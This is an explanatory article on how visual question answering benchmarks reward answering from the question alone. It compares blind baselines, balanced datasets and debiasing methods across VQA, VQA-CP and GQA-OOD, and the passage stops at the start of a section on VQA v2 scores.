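People who answered Agrawal and colleagues' yes/no questions without seeing the image scored 67.60%, 3 points below constant "yes". The two scores come from different parts of the test set, but that is unlikely to matter much. On questions that begin "Is there", the same group scored 72.48%. Constant "yes" should do better, since "yes" is the answer to 79% of the questions that begin "Is there a". Goyal and colleagues report that constant "yes" scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a".

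People's lower score does not mean they are worse at guessing in any meaningful sense. They were instructed to give plausible answers, not to maximise their score, and they had no statistics on how other annotators had answered. "No" is often a plausible guess about an unseen photograph, but it scores lower on average than "yes" unless something in the question favours it.

Across all questions, however, people who answered without seeing the image did better than constant "yes". They scored 40.81%, 11 points higher, because they also got 25.77% on number questions and 21.22% on "other" questions. They could tell from the question what kind of answer it needed, and could often guess a likely one.

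### Reading other scores against this floor

On VQA v1, people who could see the image scored 95.77% on yes/no questions, only about 25 points higher than a program that always answers "yes". Agrawal and colleagues' best model scored 80.50%. That is 9.7 points above always answering "yes", or 39% of the way from that baseline to the human score, although it is closer to human performance than to chance.

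A model can score lower on VQA v2 than on VQA v1 and still beat constant "yes" by a wider margin. When Goyal and colleagues trained and tested the same model on VQA v2, it scored 73.46% on yes/no questions, 7 points lower than on VQA v1. But constant "yes" scored over 9 points lower, so the model's lead grew from 9.7 to 12.3 points.

A score near the floor does not show that a model always answers "yes". In the made-up set of ten questions, suppose a program answers "no" to questions 1, 2, 9 and 10 and "yes" to the other six. It earns 7.2 points and agrees with the majority on six questions, the same as constant "yes", but it is right about two of the four questions whose majority answer is "no". The accuracy score does not measure the yes rate, the share of questions to which a model answers "yes", which is 60% for this program and 100% for constant "yes".

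A program with a higher score may still be answering "yes" to most questions without looking at the image. If it answered "yes" to the first eight questions and looked at the image only for the last two, it would earn 9.2 of the 10 points.

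## How much can be scored from the question alone?

A blind baseline, which uses the question without the image, scores far higher than a constant "yes". On VQA v1, the best one Agrawal and colleagues trained scored 50.39%, and the same model with the image scored 57.75%.

### From P(A) to P(A|Q)

A constant answer relies on P(A), the frequency of each answer over the whole dataset. A program that reads the question can use P(A|Q), the frequency of each answer among questions with the same wording, and pick a different favourite for each wording. Let P(q) be the share of questions with wording q, and c(a, q) the average credit that answer a earns on them. Then, summing over all wordings,

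best constant score = max over a of Σ P(q) × c(a, q)

best question-only score = Σ P(q) × (max over a of c(a, q))

The question-only score can never be the lower of the two, because the program is free to choose "yes" every time.

For example, the answer is "yes" for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". On a test with equal numbers of both and no partial credit, always answering "yes" would score (98 + 31)/2 = 64.5%. Answering "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the others would score (98 + 69)/2 = 83.5%, still without using the image.

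Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall does not stop a program from scoring well on the question alone. Suppose the answer were "yes" 98% of the time for half the questions and "no" 98% of the time for the other half. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, but a program that read the question without seeing the image could score 98%. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark needs more varied answers to each question, not just overall.

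The opening words of a question are often enough to guess the answer. Answering "yes" blind, without seeing the image, scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a". Questions that begin "How many" call for a number, and "2" is correct for 39% of them. Kafle and Kanan say blind models score well because the question limits the kind of answer that makes sense, and some answers of that kind are much more common than others. The rest of the wording can narrow the choice further. Kafle and Kanan found "What color are the trees?" 73 times in VQA v1, and the majority answer was "green" 70 times.

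### The question-only baselines

Agrawal and colleagues' baselines use progressively more of the question. These are their scores on the test-dev split:

| System | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Bag of words | 48.09 | 75.66 | 36.70 | 27.14 |
| One-layer LSTM | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
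| Two-layer LSTM with the image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

The simplest program groups questions by their first few words, with at least 30 training questions in each group, and gives each group its most common training answer. It scores 7.9 points more than always answering "yes", nearly all of it because the program no longer answers "yes" to number and "other" questions. On yes/no questions it gains only 0.2 points, because the opening words show that a question calls for "yes" or "no" but seldom help to choose between them.

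The bag-of-words model receives which of 1,000 common words occur in the question, without their order, plus 30 entries for the most common first, second and third words. A neural network picks one of the usual 1,000 answers. This model can distinguish a question about the colour of trees from one about the colour of a fire hydrant, and its score on "other" questions is almost three times the simpler program's. Those questions account for about 8.5 of the 10.6 points it gains overall, when each answer type is weighted by its share.

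An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words one at a time and updates an internal summary after each, so it can also use their order. This adds little accuracy. The one-layer version scores 0.7 points higher than the bag of words, and the two-layer version scores 2.3 points higher. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) also reports a small difference on the validation split, where a bag of words scored 48.13% and an LSTM 48.86%.

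On questions with numerical answers, the two-layer LSTM does slightly worse than the program that gives one fixed answer per question type, presumably because "2" is close to the best guess one can make without the image.

### How little the image added

Adding the image raised the two-layer model's score by 7.36 points, from 50.39 to 57.75, so the question alone was enough for 87% of the full model's score. About 6.3 points of the gain came from "other" questions, 0.9 from yes/no questions and 0.2 from number questions. In *Ask Your Neurons*, the image added 6.7 points to the best question-only model's score on the validation split.

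Agrawal and colleagues also break down the bag-of-words model's scores by question type, with and without the image. The last column shows the scores of people who saw only the question.

| Question begins | Share of questions | Model, question only | Model, with image | People, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sport | 0.81% | 37.96 | 81.12 | 17.86 |
| What animal | 0.53% | 23.12 | 59.70 | 17.67 |
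| What is | 13.84% | 23.57 | 34.28 | 16.86 |
| What color | 8.98% | 33.37 | 43.53 | 28.71 |
| How many | 10.28% | 43.78 | 40.33 | 30.45 |
| Is the | 10.16% | 70.76 | 69.87 | 65.24 |
| Is there | 3.60% | 86.50 | 86.37 | 72.48 |
| Why | 1.20% | 16.24 | 13.94 | 11.80 |

Adding the image more than doubled the model's score on questions about sports and animals, which a network trained to recognise objects should be good at, but these two types make up only 1.34% of the dataset. The image lowered the model's score on "How many" questions. With or without the image, the model did not do much better on "Is there" questions than always answering "yes", which Kafle and Kanan found scores 85.2% on the training and validation data.

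The 7.36 points are what one model from 2015 gained from its image features, which is not a measure of how many questions need the image. People gained about 42 points from seeing the image, going from 40.81% to 83.30%. The full model may also have used the image on questions that the blind version got right, so the 87% does not mean that it ignored the image in 87% of its correct answers.

### Nearest neighbour

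Agrawal and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline uses the image as well as the question, so it doesn't belong in the blind series. For each test question, it finds the four most similar training questions, picks the one whose photograph is most like the test photograph, and copies that question's most common answer. It scores 42.70%, less than the bag-of-words model scores without any image.

The nearest-neighbour method scores only 24.36% on number questions, 11 points below the fixed answer per question type. Copying the answer from a single example is a worse way to guess than always giving the most common answer. Suppose the answer to a group of questions is "2" in 60% of cases and "1" in 40%. Always saying "2" scores 60%. Copying the answer of a randomly chosen question from the group scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because it sometimes gives the less common answer. The neighbours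 were not random, but the effect is similar if the match between photographs does little to predict the count.

### Why the model beats people who cannot see the image

People who saw only the question scored 40.81% overall, almost 10 points less than the two-layer LSTM. The model did better on all three answer types, by 10.8 points on yes/no questions and by about 9 on each of the others. (The people's scores come from the test-standard split, but the model with the image scored nearly the same on both splits.)

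On sport questions, the blind bag-of-words model scored 37.96% and people scored 17.86%. The model had seen hundreds of thousands of answers from the same dataset, while the people had only their general knowledge. Tennis is the most common answer to "What sport is this?" in VQA v1, but general knowledge doesn't make it the obvious one.

In *Visual7W*, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) found the same gap on a dataset without yes/no questions. Each question has four possible answers, so chance is 25%. Without the images, an LSTM scored 46.2% and people scored 35.3%, even though each human answer was a majority vote of five people. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model had learned the answer priors from the training set, whereas the people had no training beforehand.

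An even earlier case comes from DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 questions and answers about indoor scenes. In the first version of *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) report that a question-only model scored 17.15% and people who could not see the images scored 7.34%. Their full model, which also used the image, scored 19.43%.

The 2016 version adds a look-up table, which returns the most frequent training answer to an identical question, or an empty answer if there is no match. It scored 15.44%, twice the people's score. A look-up table has no common sense, so its higher score can only have come from storing the dataset's answer frequencies. It would also have many matches in VQA v1, where almost half of the validation questions appear word for word in the training split.

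### Simple models against elaborate ones

If the question alone earns about 50% and the image adds 7 points, there is little room for a better design to score much higher. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering*, combined a bag of words with image features from an object-recognition network and trained a single layer to choose the answer. They write that the model takes no more than ten lines of code. It scored 55.72% on VQA v1's test-dev split. A model that assembled a different network for each question scored 54.80%, and one that used an outside knowledge source also scored 55.72%. Only one system in their comparison did better, with 57.22%.

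Agrawal and colleagues' model with the same two ingredients had scored 52.64%. Zhou and colleagues gained 3 points over it, mainly through careful training and a longer list of answers. That gain was larger than the differences between most of the competing designs.

Because the model is so simple, its score for each answer is the sum of a part from the words and a part from the image. Asked "What are they doing?" about one photograph, the model answered "playing baseball", which scored 8.66 from the words and 2.01 from the image. Zhou and colleagues conclude from such examples that the words usually dominate.

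The larger part of the score does not always decide the answer, though. From the words alone, "playing wii" (the Wii is a video game console) would have won with 10.62. "Playing baseball" overtook it only because the image added 2.01 to its score, less than a fifth of the total, and less than 0.05 to the score of "playing wii".

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, made a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions. Their model takes a question, an image and one of the possible answers and estimates whether the three belong together. It represents the question and the answer as averages of word vectors. On VQA v1 it scored 65.2%, close to the 66.1% of a model that learns which parts of the image and the question to focus on. The strongest published system, which also used extra training data, scored 69.9%. The simple model did much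 worse on number questions, scoring 17.6%, while the three other models with a separate figure for these questions scored between 33.5% and 39.5%.

On Visual7W their model set a new record of 67.1%, up from 62.2%. Jabri and colleagues then removed its inputs:

| Input besides the possible answers | Accuracy on Visual7W |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9 |
| Question | 58.5 |
| Image | 63.8 |
| Question and image | 67.1 |

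Given only the four possible answers, the model did slightly better than an earlier LSTM given both the question and the image (52.1%). A likely reason is that the workers who wrote the correct answers could see the photograph and those who wrote the wrong ones could not, so correct and wrong answers differ in ways a model can learn.

The image helped most on questions about actions, where it raised accuracy from 63% to 77%. Accuracy rose from 52% to 57% on colour questions, and only from 55% to 56% on counting questions.

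Jabri and colleagues offer two explanations for why elaborate models did no better than simple ones. The best models may have been those that exploited the dataset's biases best, or all of the models may have been too weak for the task and so reached similar scores. The scores fit both explanations. Either way, a small lead on these benchmarks was poor evidence that a new design was better, especially since, as Jabri and colleagues note, a model that seems better in its individual answers can score lower because it captures the biases less well.

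### Is it fair to answer from general knowledge?

Some questions can reasonably be answered from common knowledge, without the image. Visual7W asks "Why is the ground white?", with snow, sand, stones and concrete as the options. Most people would guess snow, and a useful system should be able to do the same when a photograph is blurred. In Visual7W, people who couldn't see the images did best on "why" questions, with 43.9% accuracy.

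*Ask Your Neurons* separates this kind of knowledge from quirks of the data. Its question-only model had learned that cabinets are usually brown and that a tea kettle often sits on the oven. It had also learned to answer "11" when asked how many bottles were on the desk. It answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because the training data included the same question with that answer for a different image.

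The 40.81% that people scored from the question alone is a rough guide to how much of a blind score comes from general knowledge. By that estimate, about 10 of the two-layer LSTM's 50 points come from the dataset's own answer frequencies. That is probably too low, because the model's other 40 points may not all come from general knowledge. Always answering "yes" gets almost 30 points with no knowledge. On the other hand, people who were trying to maximise their score might have done better than 40.81%.

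A transfer test by Jabri and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained their model without images on VQA v1 and tested it on Visual7W, which also uses COCO photographs. General knowledge should carry over between the datasets, but the model's accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 58.5% when it was trained on Visual7W itself. Some of the drop must come from Visual7W's longer answers and harder wrong options. Still, on questions that begin with "How", accuracy fell from 54.9% to 27.3%, barely above chance.

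A question that can be answered from general knowledge is a poor test of vision, even if answering that way is fair. A program that always answers that trees are green matches the majority answer on 70 of the 73 tree questions in VQA v1. It gets the other three wrong, and only those three require looking at the picture.

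## Did trained models rely on frequent answers even when they could see the image?

A blind baseline can show that a benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that other models use it. Between 2016 and 2021, several teams tested whether models used it by changing the image, the question or the answer frequencies. They found that models used the image but relied heavily on frequent answers, especially for yes/no questions.

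A model can use both at once. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer a, given the question Q and the image I, is

P(a | Q, I) ∝ P(a | Q) × P(I | a, Q)

The first factor is the answer prior, and the second measures how well the image fits the answer. For the "Is there a clock" questions in VQA v1, "yes" is 49 times as common as "no" (98% against 2%). The image must favour "no" by more than 49 to 1 before "no" becomes the more likely answer. A model with poor vision will rarely get such strong evidence, so it will nearly always answer "yes". That works well as long as the test has the same answer frequencies as the training data.

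### Half a question, and a different image

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models on the VQA v1 validation split. One was the two-layer LSTM with image features. The other two used attention, which gives more weight to the parts of an image that seem relevant to the question. One of these, MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling), had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

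| | LSTM with image | Co-attention model | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.13% | 57.02% | 60.36% |
| Questions with the final answer after half the words | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Share of full accuracy reached with half the words | 68% | 74% | 67% |
| Questions with one answer for at least half the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

For the second and third rows, the researchers gave each model the image and only the first half of the question. In 40 to 49% of cases, the model gave the same answer as it did to the whole question. This is weak evidence of guessing, because half a question is sometimes enough. For example, the first half of "What sport is this?" is "What sport", which anyone who can see the picture can answer.

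The last row comes from 263 questions that were each asked about at least 25 validation images. For 56% of these questions, the LSTM model gave the same answer for at least half the images. The models with attention did so less often.

Here too, the right answer may be the same for most of the images, as with the green trees in VQA v1. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh therefore checked whether the repeated answers were accurate. On questions for which a model gave the same answer for 50 to 55% of the images, accuracy was 56% for the LSTM model, 60% for the co-attention model and 73% for MCB, in each case higher than the model's overall accuracy. One reason is visual priming. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered the ground, so a model could answer "snow" every time and be right.

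The models also tended to repeat answers from similar training examples. For each test question, the researchers found the most similar training examples and measured how far their answers were from the correct one. Accuracy tended to be lower when the distance was greater, with a correlation of −0.62 for two of the models and −0.47 for MCB. In one case, the correct answer was "green cone". The LSTM model had seen the same question in training, but never with that answer, and got it wrong.

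Agrawal, Batra and Parikh point out that this behaviour is in a sense correct, since training rewards a model for capturing the dataset's statistics.

### The challenge winner on evenly split questions

Kafle and Kanan got a clearer result by testing the 2016 challenge winner on TDIUC's object-presence questions, which are evenly split between "yes" and "no". The model had been trained on VQA v1 and Visual Genome.

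| Training data | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 and Visual Genome | 86.3% | 11.2% | 48.8% |
| TDIUC | 95.02% | 92.26% | 93.6% |

The average in the first row is slightly below the 50% that always answering "yes" would score. If all the model's errors on absent objects were "yes" answers, it answered "yes" to 88.8% of the questions about absent objects and 86.3% of those about present ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the object was there.

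After training on TDIUC, the same network answered both kinds of question well. A question-only classifier scored 69.06% on the same questions, so the network needed the image to do this. It was therefore able to recognise the objects, but its earlier training data rarely required it to, because visual priming left VQA v1 with few questions about absent objects.

Balance may not explain the whole improvement, because the retrained model had also seen hundreds of thousands of TDIUC's object-presence questions, which come from a small set of templates. Still, unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the original result, because it should have lowered accuracy on the "yes" questions as well.

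### Training only on rare answers

Kafle and Kanan also asked whether questions with rare answers are simply harder. They selected the TDIUC questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times in the dataset, 46,590 for training and 22,065 for testing. They trained one copy of MCB, without attention, on all of TDIUC and another on only the rare-answer questions, and tested both on rare answers. The copy trained only on rare answers did better on every question type, although it had seen only a small fraction of the data.

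| Question type | Trained on everything | Trained on rare answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.83 | 84.34 |
| Counting | 4.87 | 29.83 |
| Sport | 71.61 | 93.74 |
| Object recognition | 63.90 | 75.89 |
| Position | 25.16 | 29.59 |
| All questions | 38.55 | 50.11 |

Kafle and Kanan conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but is biased towards common ones because this raises its overall accuracy. The large difference on colour questions fits that explanation, but the comparison favours the second copy. TDIUC has only 16 colour answers, and most of them are presumably too common to be in the rare set. The second copy therefore had only a few colours to choose from and could not wrongly answer "white", whereas in practice nobody can tell a model in advance that the answer will be rare.

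The small differences on position questions suggest that some rare answers are hard to get right whatever the training data.

### VQA-CP changes the answer frequencies

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a benchmark on which models score lower if they rely on how often each answer appeared in training. It uses the questions and images of VQA v1 and v2 but divides them differently between training and test.

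The researchers pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type and correct answer. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" were in one group if the answer was "white" and in another if it was "black". They assigned each whole group to either the training or the test split, with about a third of the data going to the test split. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions and answers appeared in training. A model may therefore have learned what "black" means, but not that it is a likely answer to this type of question.

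In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. About 90% of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "no", as Grand and Belinkov report, while most of the test answers are "yes".

The table compares each model's accuracy on the original validation split with its accuracy on the VQA-CP test split, after training on the matching data.

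| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Two-layer LSTM, question only | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Two-layer LSTM with image | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural module network | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked attention network | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

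The program in the first row should score zero on VQA-CP, because the answer it gives to each question type is never the correct one in the test. It gets about 8% only because annotators sometimes disagree.

All the models given the image lost more than 20 points. On VQA-CP v2, MCB's score fell from 77.91% to 41.01% on yes/no questions, from 37.47% to 11.96% on number questions and from 51.76% to 40.57% on "other" questions. Its yes/no score was worse than guessing by coin toss. The neural module network, which assembles a different network for each question, scored lower than the stacked attention network on the original data but higher on VQA-CP.

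These drops show that the learned frequencies often outweighed the evidence in the image. They do not mean that the models ignored the images, since MCB still scored 20 points more than the question-only LSTM on VQA-CP v2 and lost much less on "other" questions than on yes/no questions. By Bayes' rule, even a model with fairly good vision would lose accuracy when the frequencies it learned are reversed.

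### Methods designed to resist the prior

VQA-CP led to many attempts to make models less dependent on answer frequencies. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* itself introduced GVQA (grounded VQA), which uses separate components to recognise what is in the image and to work out what kind of answer the question needs. For a yes/no question such as "Is the person smiling?", GVQA extracts the word "smiling" and checks whether its image component has detected smiling.

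Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, changed the training instead. They added a second network, trained to answer from the main model's numerical summary of the question, without the image. The main model learns to answer correctly while changing that summary so that the second network fails. The training objective also rewards the main model for being more certain with the image than the second network is without it.

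RUBi, by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), also adds a question-only network during training, but uses it to change how much each example influences the main model. An example has less influence when the question alone points to the right answer, and more when it points to a wrong one. In the paper's illustration, the training loss (the error the model learns from) falls from 0.22 to 0.06 for a yellow banana and rises from 0.69 to 1.20 for a green one. The extra network is removed after training.

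These are the results on VQA-CP v2, each compared with the model that the method builds on:

| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA | 24.96 → 31.30 | 38.35 → 57.99 | 11.14 → 13.68 | 21.74 → 22.14 |
| Adversary with certainty term | 39.74 → 41.17 | 42.27 → 65.49 | 11.93 → 15.48 | 46.05 → 35.48 |
| RUBi | 38.46 → 47.11 | 42.85 → 68.65 | 12.81 → 20.28 | 43.20 → 43.18 |

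Nearly all the improvement was on yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on "other" questions hardly changed with GVQA and RUBi, and fell by more than 10 points with the adversary.

Grand and Belinkov found the same pattern when they applied the adversary to another model. On VQA-CP v1, accuracy on "Is there a" questions rose from 16.75% to 93.41%, but accuracy on "What color is the" questions fell from 47.71% to 21.36%. The retrained model sometimes gave the wrong kind of answer, such as "beach" to a question about an animal, apparently because it had lost useful information from the question along with the answer frequencies.

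On a held-out 10% of the training data, which had the same answer frequencies as the rest, the adversary lowered overall accuracy from 65.79% to 46.94%. A rise from 17% to 93% on questions beginning "Is there a" therefore needs closer examination, especially since "yes" was rare in training and common in the test.

### Reversing the shortcut

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, 2020) argue that many of these gains came from another shortcut. In VQA-CP, answers that are common in training for a given question type tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method can score well by favouring answers that were rare in training.

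To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question. It draws answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their training frequencies. If 90% of the training answers are "no" and 10% are "yes", the weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11 for "no" and 1/0.1 = 10 for "yes", so the program answers "yes" in 10/11.11 = 90% of cases.

They also trained an ordinary model, UpDn (bottom-up and top-down attention), and replaced its highest-scoring answer to every test question with its second-highest. On a yes/no question, this usually reverses the answer.

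| System | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 test | Number, VQA-CP v2 test | Other, VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no, held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 |
| UpDn without its top answer | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 |

The random program beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.78%, and on number questions, where it was 31.12%. It scored almost nothing on "other" questions, because they have too many possible answers to hit the right one by chance.

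Two common practices made this shortcut hard to notice. VQA-CP has no validation split, so most researchers chose their settings using test scores, which favours settings that reverse the training frequencies. They then checked performance under normal conditions by retraining on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are nearly equally common and reversing their frequencies makes little difference. After retraining, the inverted random program scored 64.11% on yes/no questions, close to the 65.55% for random answers that followed the training frequencies.

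Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on questions held out from the training set and focusing on the "other" category, where guessing rarely works. Results from their own simple method show why. The method pairs training questions with random images and trains the model to give the correct answer a low score for those pairs. At its strongest setting for VQA-CP, it raised overall test accuracy from 38.82% to 55.37%, higher than any published method they listed, but lowered accuracy on the held-out questions from 64.73% to 54.24%. When they trained and tested on "other" questions alone, the best gain was 2 points, from 45.96% to 47.95%, with a loss of 2.25 points on the held-out questions.

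Removing the effect of reversal may still leave a small real improvement. The criticism does not invalidate the original finding, because ordinary models were trained without any information about the change in frequencies, and their scores still fell sharply.

VQA-CP is still used. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33% overall on VQA-CP v2. An overall score like this is hard to interpret without separate results for "other" questions and for held-out training data.

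### Were the gains due to better grounding?

Some methods train a model to base its answers more on the relevant parts of an image. HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) identifies those parts from maps of where people looked to answer a question, while SCR (self-critical reasoning) can use people's written explanations. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so the model learned to depend on irrelevant parts of the image. In others they assigned random scores, either once or anew on each pass through the training data.

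| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The wrong regions worked as well as the right ones, with no statistically significant differences between the versions, so information about where to look cannot explain the gains.

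Shrestha and colleagues suggest that any interference with training helps on VQA-CP if it makes the model fit the training frequencies less closely. Accuracy on the training data did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test the idea, they added a term to the training objective that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This method used no information about image regions, and it reached 48.9% on the test when the term was applied to just 1% of the dataset.

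They also checked how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the region that affected the answer most was among the three that people had marked as most relevant. This was true of 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than those for the versions trained on wrong regions, so the methods did have some of the intended effect on grounding, but it didn't show up in their accuracy.

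### Rare answers under normal frequencies

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) object that VQA-CP's reversed answer frequencies do not resemble anything in the real world. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD ("out of distribution"), leaves the GQA training set unchanged and reports accuracy separately for frequent and rare answers.

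They divide questions into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls, and keep the groups with uneven answers. An answer belongs to a group's tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times the average count per answer in that group. Suppose four answers occur 70, 20, 6 and 4 times. The average is 25 and the limit is 30, so the first answer is the head and the other three are the tail. Because the groups are narrow, questions about the colour of roses can have a different tail from questions about the colour of violets.

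| Model | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per group | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| LSTM, question only | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

All of them did worse on rare answers, but the two models given the image scored far above the blind ones on the tail, so they had learned to use it. LXMERT, which had already trained on about 9 million image-text pairs, did best in both columns. But on 25% of questions, it still gave a head answer when the correct answer was in the tail. With a stricter definition of rare answers, this rose to 42%.

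Kervadec and colleagues also trained UpDn on two versions of GQA, one with smoothed answer frequencies and one with the original, more skewed ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.7% with the smoothed data and 59.8% with the skewed data, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% and 18.3%, respectively. Skewed training data can thus considerably reduce accuracy on rare answers while barely changing overall accuracy.

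They then compared methods that had been designed for VQA-CP, all added to UpDn:

| Method | VQA-CP v2, overall | GQA-OOD, tail |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| RUBi | 44.2 | 35.7 |
| Bias product | 39.9 | 30.8 |
| Learned mixin | 52.0 | 32.2 |

The last two methods add the training frequencies to the model's predictions during training and remove them for testing. Learned mixin also lets the model adjust how much weight they get. It had the best score on VQA-CP v2, but reducing its reliance on common answers did not make it better at recognising rare ones. On rare answers in GQA-OOD, it scored 10 points lower than plain UpDn.

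Better vision seems to help more. Kervadec and colleagues trained a smaller network on the correct list of objects from GQA's annotations instead of the photograph. Its accuracy was almost the same for rare and frequent answers. This fits Bayes' rule, since clear evidence can outweigh even a strong prior. It also suggests that the other models relied on frequent answers mostly when they could not recognize what the image showed.

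## Does balancing the dataset remove the advantage?

Balancing lowers the scores from always giving the same answer or guessing without the image, but rarely to chance. On validation data, always answering "yes" scores only about 3 points less on VQA v2 than on VQA v1, and a model that sees only the question still scores 43%.

### Cartoon scenes with the answer flipped

Zhang and colleagues balanced the yes/no questions about clip-art scenes because workers could edit those scenes but not photographs. The clip-art library had 20 human figures with movable limbs and eight facial expressions, 31 animals and 99 objects. To flip an answer, workers had to try a new expression or pose first, then move objects, and add or remove something only if nothing else worked. The question also had to stay valid, so for "Is the woman sitting on the couch?", workers could make the woman stand up but not delete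 her.

The table shows the scores of models that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the original data, and then on the balanced data. The last column gives the share of edited pairs where a model trained on balanced data answered correctly for both scenes.

| System | Original | Balanced | Both scenes of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 68.67 ("yes") | 63.85 ("no") | 0 |
| Question only | 78.90 | 63.33 | 0 |
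| Question and whole scene | 78.49 | 71.03 | 23.13 |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.20 | 74.65 | 34.73 |

On the original data, models given the scene scored almost the same as the blind model. On the balanced data, the blind model did slightly worse than always answering "no", and the models given the scene beat the blind model by 8 and 11 points.

A blind model gives the same answer to both scenes of a pair, so it never gets both right. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that the share of pairs with both answers right was the only score on these data where blind models got zero. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25% of the pairs right, so even the best model's 34.73% is modest. The same model got only 9.84% when trained on the original data.

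### Why equal totals are not enough

Zhang and colleagues could have balanced the dataset more cheaply by adding questions with the answer "no" until the totals matched. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, shows why that would have achieved little. For two answers with shares p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the answers to yes/no questions is 1 bit when both answers are equally common and 0 when one of them is always right. In VQA v1, "yes" makes up 58.83% of these answers, which gives 0.98 bits. Balancing the two answers exactly would add only 0.02 bits.

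Answers to individual question wordings are much more predictable. The 98/2 split for "Is there a clock" has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, and the 69/31 split for "Is the man standing" has 0.89 bits. Equalizing the total number of "yes" and "no" answers can leave these splits unchanged.

The same problem exists in newer benchmarks. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives an example from MME, a popular test of vision-language models. The answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, while the answer to the same question about furniture is always "no". The two questions partly balance each other in the overall count of "yes" and "no" answers, but a model that has learned both patterns can usually answer correctly without the image.

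Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to raise the entropy of the answers given the question, P(A|Q), rather than of the answers overall, P(A). If the same question is paired with two images that have different answers, a blind model, which sees only the question, gives the same answer for both and can be right about at most one (apart from partial credit).

### Finding a second photograph

Goyal and colleagues could not ask workers to edit COCO photographs, so they had them search for a suitable one:

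1. A program used VGGNet to turn each photograph into a list of numbers and found the 24 photographs with the most similar lists.
2. A worker saw these 24 photographs with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph. Their most common answer became the new correct answer.

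A question "made sense" if everything it assumed was true of the new photograph. For example, "What is the woman doing?" requires a visible woman. Workers had to pass a test on this rule before taking part.

The search produced about 479,000 second photographs. The two photographs in a pair have similar VGGNet features, so a model has to detect fairly small differences to answer correctly for both.

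Goyal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers within each question type, then averaged it across types, giving common types more weight. Balancing the dataset raised this average by 56%. For comparison, going from an 84/16 split between two answers to an even split raises entropy by about 58%.

### What happened to the scores

The next table shows validation accuracy. The third column uses a training set cut to about the size of VQA v1's, so that the amount of data does not affect the comparison.

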